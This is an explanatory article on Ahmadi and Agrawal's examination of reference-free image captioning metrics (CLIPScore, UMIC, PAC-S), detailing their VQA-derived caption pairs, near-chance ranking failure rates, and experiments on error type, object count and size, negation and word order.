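# Aishwarya Agrawal and Saba Ahmadi on the robustness of reference-free image captioning metrics

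## How reference-free metrics work and why they were trusted

Image captioning means writing a sentence that describes a picture. Human ratings of these captions are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers mostly grade captioning systems with automatic metrics. A reference-based metric compares a caption with references, which are captions that people wrote for the same image, while a reference-free metric uses only the image and the caption. Saba Ahmadi and Aishwarya Agrawal, of Mila (an AI research institute in Montreal) and the Université de Montréal, asked whether reference-free metrics can tell a correct caption from one that shares most of its words but has a very different meaning. In *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2024), they found that three metrics that agree well with human ratings still struggle to identify such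 fine-grained errors.

Ahmadi and Agrawal posted a first version of the paper in May 2023. It tested two metrics, CLIPScore and UMIC. Later that year, they presented an abstract covering only those two at a workshop on failures of large pretrained models at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The final version appeared in March 2024 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, and added a newer metric, PAC-S.

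### The trouble with counting shared words

The older metrics count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, computes the share of a caption's n-grams that also occur in the references, usually for n from one to four. It combines these shares in a geometric mean and penalizes captions that are too short. CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh introduced in *CIDEr* (2014), gives less weight to n-grams that are more common across the dataset. It then compares the caption's weighted counts with those of each reference and averages the similarities.

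The number of n-grams two sentences share is an unreliable guide to whether they mean the same thing. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) showed this with two pairs of captions in *SPICE*. "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" score as highly similar because they share a run of five words. "A shiny metal pot filled with some diced veggies" and "The pan on the stove has chopped vegetables in it" describe the same image but share no words. The problem also affected rankings of whole systems. When Anderson and colleagues scored the entries in a 2015 captioning contest alongside human captions, CIDEr ranked the human captions seventh. Their own metric, SPICE, compares the objects, attributes and relations in each sentence, and it ranked the human captions first. But SPICE still uses only text and needs references.

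Scores also depend heavily on which references are available. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *UMIC*, gave the example of a photo of a dog in the snow with a stick in its mouth, which a system had captioned "A dog standing on the snow with a dog". The caption's CIDEr score was 3.17 against one human reference and 0.28 against another that was equally good. People gave the caption 1.9 out of 5. Researchers usually reduce the problem by collecting several references per image, which costs money. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, questioned whether references are needed at all, since people judge a caption just by looking at the image and reading the text.

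### Three metrics without references

CLIPScore relies on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web. CLIP has separate image and text encoders, each of which turns its input into a vector of 512 numbers. Training adjusts the encoders so that the vectors of an image and a caption point in similar directions only if the two match.

To score a caption, Hessel and colleagues put the words "A photo depicts" in front of it and run it through the text encoder, which gives a vector c. The image encoder cuts the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and produces a vector v. The next step is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is then

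CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

If a caption has a cosine of 0.28 with its image, its CLIPScore is 2.5 × 0.28 = 0.70. A second caption with a cosine of 0.26 scores 0.65 and ranks lower. Multiplying by 2.5 makes the scores easier to read without changing their order. Hessel and colleagues observed cosines from about zero to about 0.4, so the multiplied scores range from roughly 0 to 1. The formula also sets negative scores to zero as a precaution, although Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine.

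This design encodes the image and the caption separately, each as a single vector, and compares only those two vectors. No step compares a particular word with a particular part of the image. The score can therefore distinguish "a dog chasing a cat" from "a cat chasing a dog" only if the caption's vector preserves who is chasing whom.

UMIC works differently. Lee and colleagues started from UNITER, a model that processes the words of a caption and the objects detected in an image together, and whose original training included predicting whether the two belong together. UNITER produces one joint vector for the pair, and a final layer converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it further, to score human captions above four sorts of corrupted caption:

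- a caption with about 30% of its words replaced by other nouns, verbs or adjectives;
- a caption from another image, which half the time is a hard negative, taken from an image that looks similar;
- a caption with words repeated or missing;
- a caption with its words in a scrambled order.

The training penalty for a correct and a corrupted caption is max(0, 0.2 − (S(correct) − S(corrupted))), where S is the score. If the correct caption gets 0.9 and the corrupted one 0.8, the penalty is 0.1, and training pushes the scores apart. Once the gap reaches 0.2, the penalty is zero. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a caption mentions three giraffes, but the picture shows two. Fine-tuning lowered its score from 0.77 to 0.35, closer to the human rating of 0.20. In another, the object detector missed a baseball bat, and a passable caption about a man swinging one got 0.09, while the human rating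 was 0.45.

PAC-S keeps CLIP's two encoders and the CLIPScore formula, with a factor of 2 instead of 2.5. In *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*, Sarto, Barraco and colleagues (2023) argued that text from the web is a poor model of a good caption, so they retrained the last layer of each encoder on COCO, a collection of more than 120,000 images with five human captions each. They also added matching pairs, using an image generator to draw a new picture for every human caption and a captioning model to write a new caption for every real image. These added pairs had a small weight in training. The wrong examples were only the mismatched pairs within each training batch, so PAC-S, unlike UMIC, did not train on corrupted captions.

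### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers usually validate a metric by comparing its ordering of captions with people's, using a statistic called Kendall's tau. Across all pairs of rated captions, tau is the number that the metric and the people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total. It is 1 for identical orderings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If they agree on 75 pairs out of 100 and disagree on 25, tau is 0.5. Human ratings contain many ties because people choose from four or five grades. Variants of tau correct for ties in different ways, which makes some published figures hard to compare. Papers on captioning often multiply tau by 100. Anderson and colleagues measured a tau of 73 between human raters on one of the standard datasets, so 73 is a more realistic standard for a metric than 100.

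Hessel and colleagues reported results on two main sets of ratings. For Flickr8K-Expert, three experts rated each of 5,664 image-caption pairs on a scale from 1 to 4. Composite has about 12,000 ratings from 1 to 5. The table gives the figures from Hessel and colleagues and those that Sarto and colleagues later reported for PAC-S, all in the same variant of tau.

| Metric | Needs references | Flickr8K-Expert | Composite |
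|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | yes | 30.8 | 30.6 |
| CIDEr | yes | 43.9 | 37.7 |
| SPICE | yes | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| CLIPScore | no | 51.2 | 53.8 |
| PAC-S | no | 54.3 | 55.7 |

UMIC reached 46.8 on the Flickr8K ratings, also ahead of SPICE. It was surprising in 2021 that a general-purpose model, with no references and no training on caption ratings, matched human judgments better than metrics with four or five references per image. Hessel and colleagues also checked whether CLIP had memorized the test images from the web. They had two systems caption 250 of their own photographs, none of which had been posted online, and human judges picked the more accurate caption for each by majority vote. CLIPScore gave the winning caption the higher score in 86% of cases, while the judges agreed with one another in 93%.

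Hessel and colleagues reported where CLIPScore did badly. A good caption for a news photograph often names people or events that a viewer could not identify from the image. CLIPScore matched human preferences between two news captions 65% of the time, against 93% for METEOR, a reference-based metric that also matches synonyms and word stems. The annotators chose the caption closer to the published one, which suits a reference-based metric. Hessel and colleagues advised against reference-free evaluation for news captions. On captions written to be engaging, CLIPScore did no better than always choosing by length. Even for plain descriptions, they recommended reporting a metric such as CLIPScore alongside a strong text-based one such as SPICE. They also suggested using CLIPScore as a reward for training caption generators, which would push the generators toward any captions that CLIPScore wrongly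 scores high.

### What the ratings contained

A high tau means that a metric orders a particular collection of captions much as people do, so its value as evidence depends on the collection. Lee and colleagues found that the human ratings in both datasets are unevenly distributed. In Flickr8K, a retrieval system matched captions from the dataset to images, and most of the captions had little to do with their images. Most of the ratings fall below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Composite, most ratings are near 0 or near 1. A metric can get a high tau on such data by separating captions that fit from captions that clearly do not.

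Lee and colleagues therefore gathered ratings for 1,000 captions from four newer captioning systems, with scores spread more evenly. UMIC's tau fell from 56.1 on Composite to 32.8 on the new set, and its lead over CIDEr shrank from 8.8 points to 2.1. Some of the fall may come from noise in the ratings, since the five raters per caption agreed only moderately. But one would expect the lead to shrink if much of it had come from the obvious cases.

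Pascal-50S, a dataset by Vedantam and colleagues, allows a closer look because it consists of 4,000 pairs of captions sorted by type. In one type, people wrote both captions and one of them is wrong for the image. CLIPScore picked the right caption in 99.3% of these pairs. In another type, people wrote both captions and both are correct, and there CLIPScore matched the human preference in only 56.5%, where guessing gives 50% and SPICE reached 63.6%. (These are the figures as Hessel and colleagues corrected them in 2022, having first used the wrong set of human judgments.)

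Neither number is strong evidence that a metric can detect subtle errors. In the first type of pair, the wrong caption describes a different image picked at random, and even BLEU-4 got 90.6% of these pairs right. In the second type, neither caption contains an error. The human judges also never saw the image and only decided which caption was more similar to a reference sentence. The hard pairs in Pascal-50S therefore depend on preference, and the dataset lacks pairs in which a correct caption competes with a wrong one that reads almost the same.

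Hessel and colleagues did run one test on pairs like that, using the FOIL dataset, which Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues introduced in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (2017). Shekhar and colleagues took human captions from COCO and replaced a single noun with another from the same broad category, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". They replaced a noun only if more than one of the image's captions used it and the new object was absent from the picture. For each image, they kept the wrong caption that had the highest probability under a captioning model.

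CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score in 87.2% of the pairs. PAC-S later reached 89.9% on a smaller set of FOIL images. People were right about 92% of the time when they saw one caption and had to say whether it was correct. That is harder than choosing between two captions, so the real gap between CLIPScore and people is probably larger than five points. CIDEr scored lower than CLIPScore with one reference (82.5%) but higher with four (90.6%). The extra references help partly because Shekhar and colleagues, who built the dataset, swapped only nouns that several people had used for the image, so the other references tend to contain the right word.

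FOIL was good evidence that CLIPScore detects a wrong object in an otherwise accurate sentence. But every error in FOIL replaces the name of a prominent object with another name, from a vocabulary of 73. Captioning systems make other mistakes too. Anderson and colleagues found no convincing sign that any entry in the 2015 contest could count. A metric could get every FOIL pair right and still score "three giraffes" above "two giraffes" for a picture of two.

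## Ranking correct captions against a model's plausible mistakes

To test the metrics on subtle errors, Ahmadi and Agrawal needed pairs of captions that differ in one detail. They wanted to vary more kinds of detail than the object names in FOIL, so they built the pairs from visual question answering (VQA), a task in which a system gives a short answer to a question about an image. Combining a question with a right and then a wrong answer gives two statements that share most of their words.

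### From questions to captions

The questions come from VQAv2, a standard dataset in which ten people answered each question about a photograph. Its validation set, which models do not train on, has 214,354 questions. Ahmadi and Agrawal took the wrong answers from ALBEF, a model pretrained on images and text, which they fine-tuned on VQAv2 and ran on the validation questions. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues found in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) that ALBEF scores about 72% on this set, so it supplies plenty of real mistakes.

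Ahmadi and Agrawal counted an answer as correct if it matched at least three of the ten human answers and as incorrect if it matched none. They dropped answers with one or two matches. This left 135,908 correct and 43,389 incorrect answers, 179,297 in all.

GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, then turned each question and answer into a sentence. VQAv2 has 64 predefined question types, such as "how many" and "what color". For each type, Ahmadi and Agrawal picked four questions from the training set and wrote the matching sentences themselves. Each prompt contained the four examples for the question's type, followed by the new question and answer. If a question fit none of the types, the prompt instead contained eight examples drawn at random from the whole pool.

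One of the paper's examples is a photo of a person in yellow pants with a red car. A model asked for the color of the pants might answer "red". The correct caption would then read roughly "The color of the pants is yellow", and the incorrect one "The color of the pants is red". The incorrect caption still makes sense, and the picture does contain something red. Ahmadi and Agrawal wanted errors like this because captioning systems also produce sentences that are plausible and partly right.

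They explained why they did not rely on three existing tests. FOIL changes only nouns. ARO, which tests attributes, relations and word order, includes pairs such as "The horse is eating the grass" and "The grass is eating the horse". Earlier research had shown that models can easily tell that such odd sentences are wrong. Winoground, a set of captions that people wrote to test how models combine words and images, has only 1,600 samples and no labels for color, time or counting. Some of its captions are also ambiguous.

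The objection that the incorrect captions are odd sentences is strong for ARO but weak for FOIL, where a caption with "bicycle" often makes as much sense as one with "motorcycle". Winoground is large enough to estimate an overall failure rate to within a few percentage points, so its small size is mainly a problem for comparing types of error.

### Averages over different questions

Ahmadi and Agrawal first scored all 179,297 captions and compared the average for the correct ones with the average for the incorrect ones, without pairing them. They rescaled each metric's scores so that the lowest in an experiment became 0 and the highest became 1, so these averages are not raw scores. CLIPScore averaged 0.480 for correct captions and 0.481 for incorrect ones, and UMIC averaged 0.394 and 0.403. Only PAC-S averaged higher for correct captions, at 0.558 compared with 0.549. For all three metrics,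 the two sets of scores overlapped heavily.

On average, CLIPScore and UMIC score the incorrect captions slightly higher than the correct ones. But the correct captions come from questions that ALBEF got right and the incorrect ones from questions it got wrong, so the two groups differ in subject as well as in truth. Ahmadi and Agrawal broke the averages down by answer type but did not consider whether the mix of types could itself produce this difference, and their figures suggest it could.

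Captions from yes/no questions get low CLIPScores whether they are right (0.457) or wrong (0.470). Correct captions from open questions, whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number, average 0.512. The published averages imply that yes/no questions supplied about half of the correct captions but only about an eighth of the incorrect ones, which pulls the correct average down. If the correct captions had the same mix of question types as the incorrect ones, the reversal would disappear for both metrics, with correct captions averaging about 0.493 on CLIPScore against 0.481 for incorrect ones, and about 0.413 on UMIC against 0.403.

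The mix does not explain everything. If the incorrect captions are instead given the mix of the correct ones, CLIPScore still gives the correct captions a slightly higher average (0.480 to 0.477), but UMIC gives the incorrect ones a higher average (0.399 to 0.394). Within the yes/no group, all three metrics gave incorrect captions the higher average, perhaps partly because the answer "no" usually becomes a sentence containing "not". Even within a group, though, the correct and incorrect captions concern different images. For example, ALBEF probably counts better in simple scenes, and simple scenes may get different scores for reasons unrelated to the count.

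### Pairs that share a question

The main test avoids this problem. For each question that ALBEF answered wrongly, Ahmadi and Agrawal made a second caption from the human answer and checked which caption scored higher for the image. They studied yes/no questions separately, which left 38,383 pairs in this test.

Ahmadi and Agrawal measured the word overlap between the captions in each pair with an F1 score, which combines the share of the first caption's words that occur in the second with the share of the second's that occur in the first. Two seven-word captions that differ in one word have an F1 of 6/7, or about 0.86. The new pairs averaged 0.725. For comparison, they paired correct human captions in the Composite dataset with incorrect captions from a captioning model, and these pairs averaged 0.224. They counted a model's caption as incorrect if people rated it 4 or lower out of 5. This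 definition is loose, but a stricter one would be unlikely to remove such a large difference in overlap.

| Metric | Average, correct caption | Average, incorrect caption | Ranking failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.479 | 0.468 | 46.34% |
| UMIC | 0.422 | 0.404 | 45.99% |
| PAC-S | 0.542 | 0.535 | 46.84% |

A metric that picked at random would fail on 50% of the pairs. With this many pairs, chance would rarely move that figure by more than half a point, so the metrics do detect something, but very little. Their failure rates differ by less than one point, and even UMIC, which was trained on corrupted captions, did hardly better than the other two.

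People did much better. Ahmadi and Agrawal showed 2,000 pairs with their images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and asked which caption matched the image better. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority chose the wrong caption for 15.4% of the pairs. The pairs are therefore somewhat hard for people too, but people can pick the correct caption in most of them.

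### Why the averages look better than the rankings

All three metrics gave correct captions a higher average score in the paired test, and each difference was statistically significant. This is compatible with a failure rate near 50% because the average advantage is small compared with the variation from pair to pair, so other factors can outweigh a caption's correctness. CLIPScore's average advantage was 0.011. If the differences are normally distributed, its failure rate of 46.34% implies a standard deviation of about 0.12, eleven times the advantage.

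Hessel and colleagues score a captioning system by averaging CLIPScore over its captions, and averaging over many captions reduces this variation. Suppose one system describes 1,000 images correctly and another makes a subtle error in every caption. The average difference would still be about 0.011, but its standard deviation would fall to 0.12/√1000, or about 0.004, so the correct system would almost always score higher.

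Researchers usually compare systems that are much closer than that. If the better system avoids a subtle error in only 5% of its captions, its expected advantage falls to about 0.0006. If the systems' scores on the other images vary as much as they do in these pairs, the better system would win only about 56% of the time. Averaging over a larger test set removes only random variation, so it will not correct a metric that consistently gives higher scores to one system's style of caption.

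So CLIPScore may still be useful for telling a good captioning system from a bad one, despite the 46% figure. The figure is a bigger problem for uses that depend on single scores, such as choosing the best of several captions for an image or removing false captions from a training set.

### Faulty sentences and wrong labels

Some of the pairs are defective because GPT-J can garble a sentence and an answer marked incorrect can be right. Both problems push the failure rate towards 50%, so they could make the metrics look worse than they are.

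Ahmadi and Agrawal had five workers check each of 2,000 converted captions, half from correct answers and half from incorrect ones. The majority judged 255 captions (about 13%) faulty. At least two workers agreed that the grammar was wrong in 30 captions, that information was missing in 24, and that information was added or distorted in 17. These faults account for at most 71 of the 255 captions, so in most cases the workers did not agree on what the fault was. Some of these captions may have only sounded awkward.

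Wrong labels arise because VQA scoring compares text strings. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, a model answered "kite" and got no credit because the human answer was "kites", although all five raters accepted it. When people judged the answers, measured accuracy rose by up to 33.5 percentage points. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, examined 400 answers that raters had accepted but string matching had marked wrong. About 34% belonged to questions with several valid answers, 28% gave more or less detail than the human answers, and 21% were synonyms (an answer could fall into more than one category). One question was "What are the sticks for?", to which "balance" and "pushing" are both correct answers. If such a question entered the caption test, both captions would be correct and a metric would have no error to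 detect.

These studies probably overstate the problem for ALBEF. Agrawal and colleagues found that human judging usually helped a model's score more when the model was trained on one dataset and tested on another, because it had not learned the expected form of the answers. Ahmadi and Agrawal, however, fine-tuned ALBEF on VQAv2 itself. For models trained and tested on VQAv2, Agrawal and colleagues found that human judges gave lower accuracy than string matching, partly because some of the original human answers were doubtful. For example, when ten people were asked how many spots were on an animal, five said 100 and the others gave answers from 20 to 200, but four out of five raters later rejected "100". Agrawal and colleagues ran these checks on a different model, ViLBERT, so they are only indirect evidence about ALBEF.

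Even a fair number of wrong labels would barely change the result. Suppose that 10% of the pairs have no wrong caption and that CLIPScore only guesses on them, failing half the time. If x is its failure rate on the remaining 90%, then

0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × x = 46.34,

which gives x = 45.9%. The correction is less than half a point because guessing on the bad pairs gives almost the same failure rate as CLIPScore's overall result.

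Even if CLIPScore gave ALBEF's answer the higher score in every mislabeled pair, so that all of them counted as failures, its failure rate on the other pairs would be 40.4%. If 13% of captions are also faulty sentences, independently of one another, about 24% of pairs contain at least one. Together, wrong labels and faulty sentences could spoil about 32% of the pairs. If CLIPScore's scores ranked those pairs at random, it would still fail on about 45% of the rest. For its failure rate on the good pairs to match the human rate of 15.4%, about nine in ten pairs would have to be unusable.

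The same noise affects the human failure rate. If people also had to guess on 10% of the pairs, their failure rate on the rest would be about 11.6%, so the noise makes the gap between people and metrics look smaller than it is. Using a large language model to check the answers could make the test cleaner. Mañas and colleagues had one grade VQA answers against the human ones, and it recovered most of the correct answers that string matching had missed.

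### Whether the captions are realistic

A more serious objection is that people do not caption pictures this way. A sentence made from a question states one fact, such as the time on a clock or the brand of a laptop, while a typical COCO caption sums up the scene. Ahmadi and Agrawal acknowledged the difference, citing earlier work that found significantly different distributions of nouns, verbs and adjectives in COCO captions and in VQA questions and answers. They replied that VQA questions require a deeper understanding of images than human captions usually capture, which makes the sentences valuable for a stress test.

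That reply justifies using the test to find a weakness, but 46% is not an estimate of how often the metrics go wrong on ordinary captions. A captioning system chooses what to mention and can leave out a brand it cannot read, whereas ALBEF had to answer whatever people asked. The captions' unfamiliar style could also make the metrics less sensitive, since PAC-S was trained on COCO captions and CLIP on captions from the web. But style alone cannot explain the failures, because both captions in a pair have nearly the same style.

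The test is also harder because every pair comes from a question that ALBEF got wrong. ALBEF learned partly by matching images with texts, much as CLIP did, so CLIP is probably more likely than average to miss the details that ALBEF misses. The metrics would presumably do better on a random sample of false statements about images. But a metric has to catch the errors that models make, and if metrics and captioning systems tend to miss the same details, those errors are the ones it is most likely to miss.

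### Why CLIPScore did so much better on FOIL

CLIPScore picked the true caption in 87.2% of FOIL pairs and in about 54% of the VQA pairs. Both tests keep most of the caption fixed, so shared words alone cannot explain the difference. The type of error probably explains much of it. The wrong noun in a FOIL caption names something absent from the picture, and CLIP's training makes it good at detecting which objects are present. In the VQA pairs, the wrong answer may be a color, count, time or brand, and it often names something visible.

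Ahmadi and Agrawal's averages for different types of question support this explanation. The table shows the average score of correct captions minus that of incorrect ones, so a negative number means incorrect captions scored higher.

| Question type | CLIPScore | UMIC | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| What animal | 0.108 | 0.065 | 0.135 |
| What sport | 0.104 | 0.043 | 0.115 |
| Where | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0.059 |
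| What brand | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| What color | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.028 |
| How many | −0.007 | −0.018 | 0.003 |
| What time | −0.064 | −0.051 | −0.036 |

CLIPScore and PAC-S are best at distinguishing correct captions from incorrect ones for animals and sports, where a wrong answer changes the main subject of the picture, as in FOIL. CLIPScore's advantage for colors is about a ninth as large as for animals. This fits with CLIPScore representing each caption and each image as a single vector. If the picture contains pants and something red, "The color of the pants is red" may match it quite well even when the pants are yellow. UMIC's advantage is largest for colors, possibly because its training included captions with replaced adjectives. None of the metrics handles counting well.

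These averages come from the first, unpaired comparison, so the correct and incorrect captions in each row concern different questions. The small differences are therefore unreliable, and the negative figures for time may partly reflect different kinds of image. The large advantages for animals and sports are harder to explain this way.

The two tests differ in more than the type of error. FOIL has human-written sentences and cleaner labels, and its wrong captions do not come from a model's failures on the same images. Ahmadi and Agrawal changed all of these at once, so their comparison cannot show how much of the drop from 87% to 54% is due to the type of error alone.

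## Experiments that change one feature of a caption at a time

The pairs in the ranking test differ in too many ways to show which features of a caption raise or lower its score. Ahmadi and Agrawal therefore ran experiments that each varied one feature: the kind of error, the number or size of the objects in the caption, negation, or word order. Some used sentences that GPT-J made from VQA questions, as before. Others used the template "There is a [object]". Human checkers found no faults in a sample of 100 template sentences.

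Ahmadi and Agrawal tested each difference between two averages with a t-test, which gives the probability p of a difference at least that large if the true averages were equal. Every comparison they reported had p below 0.01. But each experiment had more than 19,000 images or questions, enough for even a trivial difference to fall below that threshold, so the size of a difference matters more than its significance.

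Ahmadi and Agrawal rescaled each metric's scores to run from 0 to 1 separately in each experiment, so averages from different experiments are not comparable. A raw CLIPScore of 0.7 would become 0.5 in an experiment with scores from 0.4 to 1.0, but 0.625 in one with scores from 0.2 to 1.0. Comparing the size of a gap across metrics is also risky, because each metric's scale depends on its lowest- and highest-scoring captions. Rescaling does not change the order of captions, so it does not affect ranking failure rates, but among these experiments only those on negation and word order have published failure rates.

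### Plausible errors and nonsense

The experiment on kinds of error used questions about colors, times, numbers and brands. The answers are never objects, so replacing one with an object's name always makes the sentence false. Ahmadi and Agrawal made 23,841 sets of four captions. One caption in each set had the true answer. In the other three, they replaced it with a plausible wrong answer, an object from the image or a random answer. They drew the plausible wrong answers at random from the true answers to questions of the same type, so a color usually replaced a color.

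| Answer in the caption | CLIPScore | UMIC | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.501 | 0.487 | 0.576 |
| Plausible wrong answer | 0.474 | 0.242 | 0.527 |
| Object from the image | 0.526 | 0.354 | 0.601 |
| Random answer | 0.458 | 0.275 | 0.522 |

In one example, the true caption is "The color of the grass is brown", with a CLIPScore of 0.405. Replacing "brown" with the random word "grill" lowers the score to 0.367, but replacing it with "giraffe", an animal in the picture, raises it to 0.736. PAC-S also scores the giraffe caption highest, at 0.620 against 0.532 for the true one. UMIC scores the true caption highest, at 0.475, but gives "giraffe" 0.384 and the plausible answer "green, white" only 0.197.

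Ahmadi and Agrawal concluded that the metrics are less sensitive to implausibility errors (captions that make no sense for any image) than to visual grounding errors (plausible captions that don't match the image). They based this on implausible captions that also name an object in the image, so the experiment changed two things at once.

The random answers, which Ahmadi and Agrawal did not discuss in this connection, suggest a different reading. Most are also implausible, but they lower the average CLIPScore by 0.043 and PAC-S by 0.054, slightly more than plausible wrong answers do (0.027 and 0.049). Random answers lower UMIC by 0.212, and plausible wrong answers lower it by 0.245. An implausible answer therefore lowers a caption's score about as much as a plausible wrong one, unless it names something visible in the picture. The metrics seem to respond mainly to whether the words match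 something in the picture, and much less to whether the sentence makes sense.

A cleaner test would add plausible wrong answers that name something visible, such as "red" for yellow pants next to a red car. ALBEF's mistakes in the ranking test included answers like that. UMIC's average advantage for correct captions was only 0.018 in that test, compared with 0.245 in this one. The questions and the rescaling also differ, but probably not enough to explain such a large change. UMIC's training on captions with replaced words may also have helped it in this test, because Lee and colleagues chose replacements with the same part of speech, so a color could replace a color.

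### Naming more objects, or larger ones

To vary the number of objects mentioned, Ahmadi and Agrawal took 19,412 COCO images with at least three labeled objects and wrote captions that named one, two or three of them, such as "There is a person, a sports ball and a baseball bat." To vary object size, they used 24,610 images and named either a large object or a small one. An image may contain one car nearby and another far away, so they first added up the areas of all objects with the same name. They also scored every sentence with its words shuffled, as in "A there pizza is."

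| Caption | CLIPScore | CLIPScore, shuffled | UMIC | UMIC, shuffled | PAC-S | PAC-S, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.449 | 0.445 | 0.205 | 0.139 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Two objects | 0.512 | 0.499 | 0.212 | 0.148 | 0.540 | 0.541 |
| Three objects | 0.561 | 0.540 | 0.195 | 0.169 | 0.578 | 0.576 |
| Small object | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.317 | 0.205 | 0.492 | 0.495 |
| Large object | 0.434 | 0.436 | 0.232 | 0.170 | 0.580 | 0.590 |

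(The rows on number and the rows on size have separate scales.)

CLIPScore and PAC-S rise with each additional object a caption mentions, while UMIC hardly changes. CLIPScore and PAC-S are also higher for captions that mention large objects, but UMIC is higher for those that mention small ones. For a photo with a pizza and a knife, "There is a pizza" gets a CLIPScore of 0.632 and "There is a knife" gets 0.460, while their UMIC scores are 0.469 and 0.507.

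Ahmadi and Agrawal declined to call these effects good or bad. All the unshuffled captions are true, and one that names three objects is more informative than one that names a single object, so it may deserve a higher score. The effect would be harmful if naming extra objects offset the penalty for a mistake elsewhere in the caption. The experiment cannot show whether this happens, because none of its captions names an absent object. The experiment also varies how many kinds of object a caption names, which has little to do with counting. CLIP is poor at counting. In *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that "zero" was the number word closest to both "fewer" and "more" in CLIP's text vectors.

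The size effect is harder to interpret. Ahmadi and Agrawal noted that salience, or how much an object stands out, could be a confound they had not accounted for. A large object may be the subject of a photo or the table under a meal. Large and small objects also tend to be different kinds of things. In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that scores peak when an object covers 50–70% of the image, so a larger object does not always raise the score.

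Ahmadi and Agrawal did not explain why UMIC shows the opposite pattern. Its underlying model, UNITER, may contribute because it receives each detected object as a separate input, instead of one vector for the whole image. That could remove the advantage of large objects, but it would not explain why small ones score higher.

### Negation

To test negation, Ahmadi and Agrawal made two captions from each of 80,530 yes/no questions, one with the true answer and one with the opposite. The false caption scored higher in 41.36% of cases for CLIPScore, 44.24% for UMIC and 41.83% for PAC-S. These rates are a little lower than the 46% in the ranking test, but still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

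Part of this success may not depend on the image. A metric that always gave the sentence without "not" the higher score would be right only when the true answer was "yes". If 59% of the true answers were "yes", that rule alone would give CLIPScore's failure rate. Ahmadi and Agrawal did not report results separately for questions with "yes" and "no" answers.

In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) looked for the source of the problem inside CLIP's text encoder. CLIP gave the right sentence the higher score in about 69% of pairs such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". They then ran the sentence without "no" through the encoder repeatedly, each time replacing one internal activation with the matching one from the sentence with "no", and measured how much the score changed.

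In pairs that CLIP got clearly right, the early layers held the information about negation at the word "no". This information moved to later positions around the fourth of twelve layers, and in the last layers it was concentrated at the final position, which supplies the caption's vector. The encoder attended to "no" about as strongly in the pairs that CLIP got wrong, so the errors do not seem to come from a lack of attention to the word.

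The size of the object in the picture mattered more. When Quantmeyer and colleagues kept only images in which the named object was present and filled at least a tenth of the picture, accuracy rose to 85%. Some failures on negation may therefore be failures to detect a small object.

### Word order

Ahmadi and Agrawal also shuffled the words of 214,354 captions made from true answers. CLIPScore failed to score the original above the shuffled version in 34.32% of cases, while UMIC failed in only 9.18%. UMIC had an advantage because its training included captions with scrambled words. It was less reliable at detecting errors in grammatical sentences, failing 46% of the time in the ranking test.

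The paper's sentence on PAC-S is ambiguous. Read literally, it means that PAC-S scored the correct caption higher in 43.05% of cases and so failed in about 57%. But 43.05% is more likely the failure rate, because the paper presents it as a shortcoming alongside the other two metrics' failure rates, and PAC-S gave correct captions a slightly higher average score (0.548 versus 0.539). On either reading, PAC-S is the least sensitive of the three metrics to word order.

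The shuffled template sentences allow a comparison between the effect of word order and the effect of the number and size of the objects mentioned. Scrambled captions with three objects have a higher average CLIPScore (0.540) than well-formed captions with two (0.512), and scrambled captions about a large object score higher than well-formed ones about a small object. PAC-S shows the same pattern. UMIC, however, gives every well-formed type of caption a higher average score than every scrambled type in this experiment.

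Readers can still tell what "There is a pizza" is about after its words are scrambled, so ignoring word order matters less for that caption than for "a dog chasing a cat".

### Explanations from inside CLIP

Ahmadi and Agrawal argued that the metrics fail because their underlying models, CLIP and UNITER, don't capture objects, attributes and relations well enough. They suggested using models that represent each object separately and training with hard negatives. This diagnosis is plausible, but it mostly leaves open why the models fail. They did not examine the models' internal representations, though other researchers have done so for CLIP.

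Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argued that in a space like CLIP's, the ideal vector for two objects is the sum of their separate vectors, rescaled to length 1. This would explain why naming more objects raises the score. Suppose that an image contains n objects, that their vectors are at right angles to each other, and that a caption correctly names k of them. If the caption and the image are both sums of the same object vectors, their cosine is

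k / (√k × √n) = √(k/n).

In this model, the cosine for an image with three objects is 0.58 when the caption names one of them, 0.82 when it names two and 1 when it names all three. Real CLIP cosines are far lower, but the increases can still be compared. The model's gain from the third object is 77% of its gain from the second. For CLIPScore it was 78% (0.049 against 0.063), but for PAC-S it was 95%, so the close match for CLIPScore may be luck. The model also fits the giraffe caption, because the word "giraffe" adds a vector that the image also contains, regardless of what the caption says about the grass.

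Adding vectors loses information about which attribute belongs to which object. Kang and colleagues treated an attribute as a small shift of the object's vector toward the attribute's word. A red car and a black ball then give the same sum as a black car and a red ball: car + ball + red + black (leaving out the weights). They concluded that no space like CLIP's can represent both basic content and the pairing of attributes with objects, and they derived similar conflicts for spatial relations and negation.

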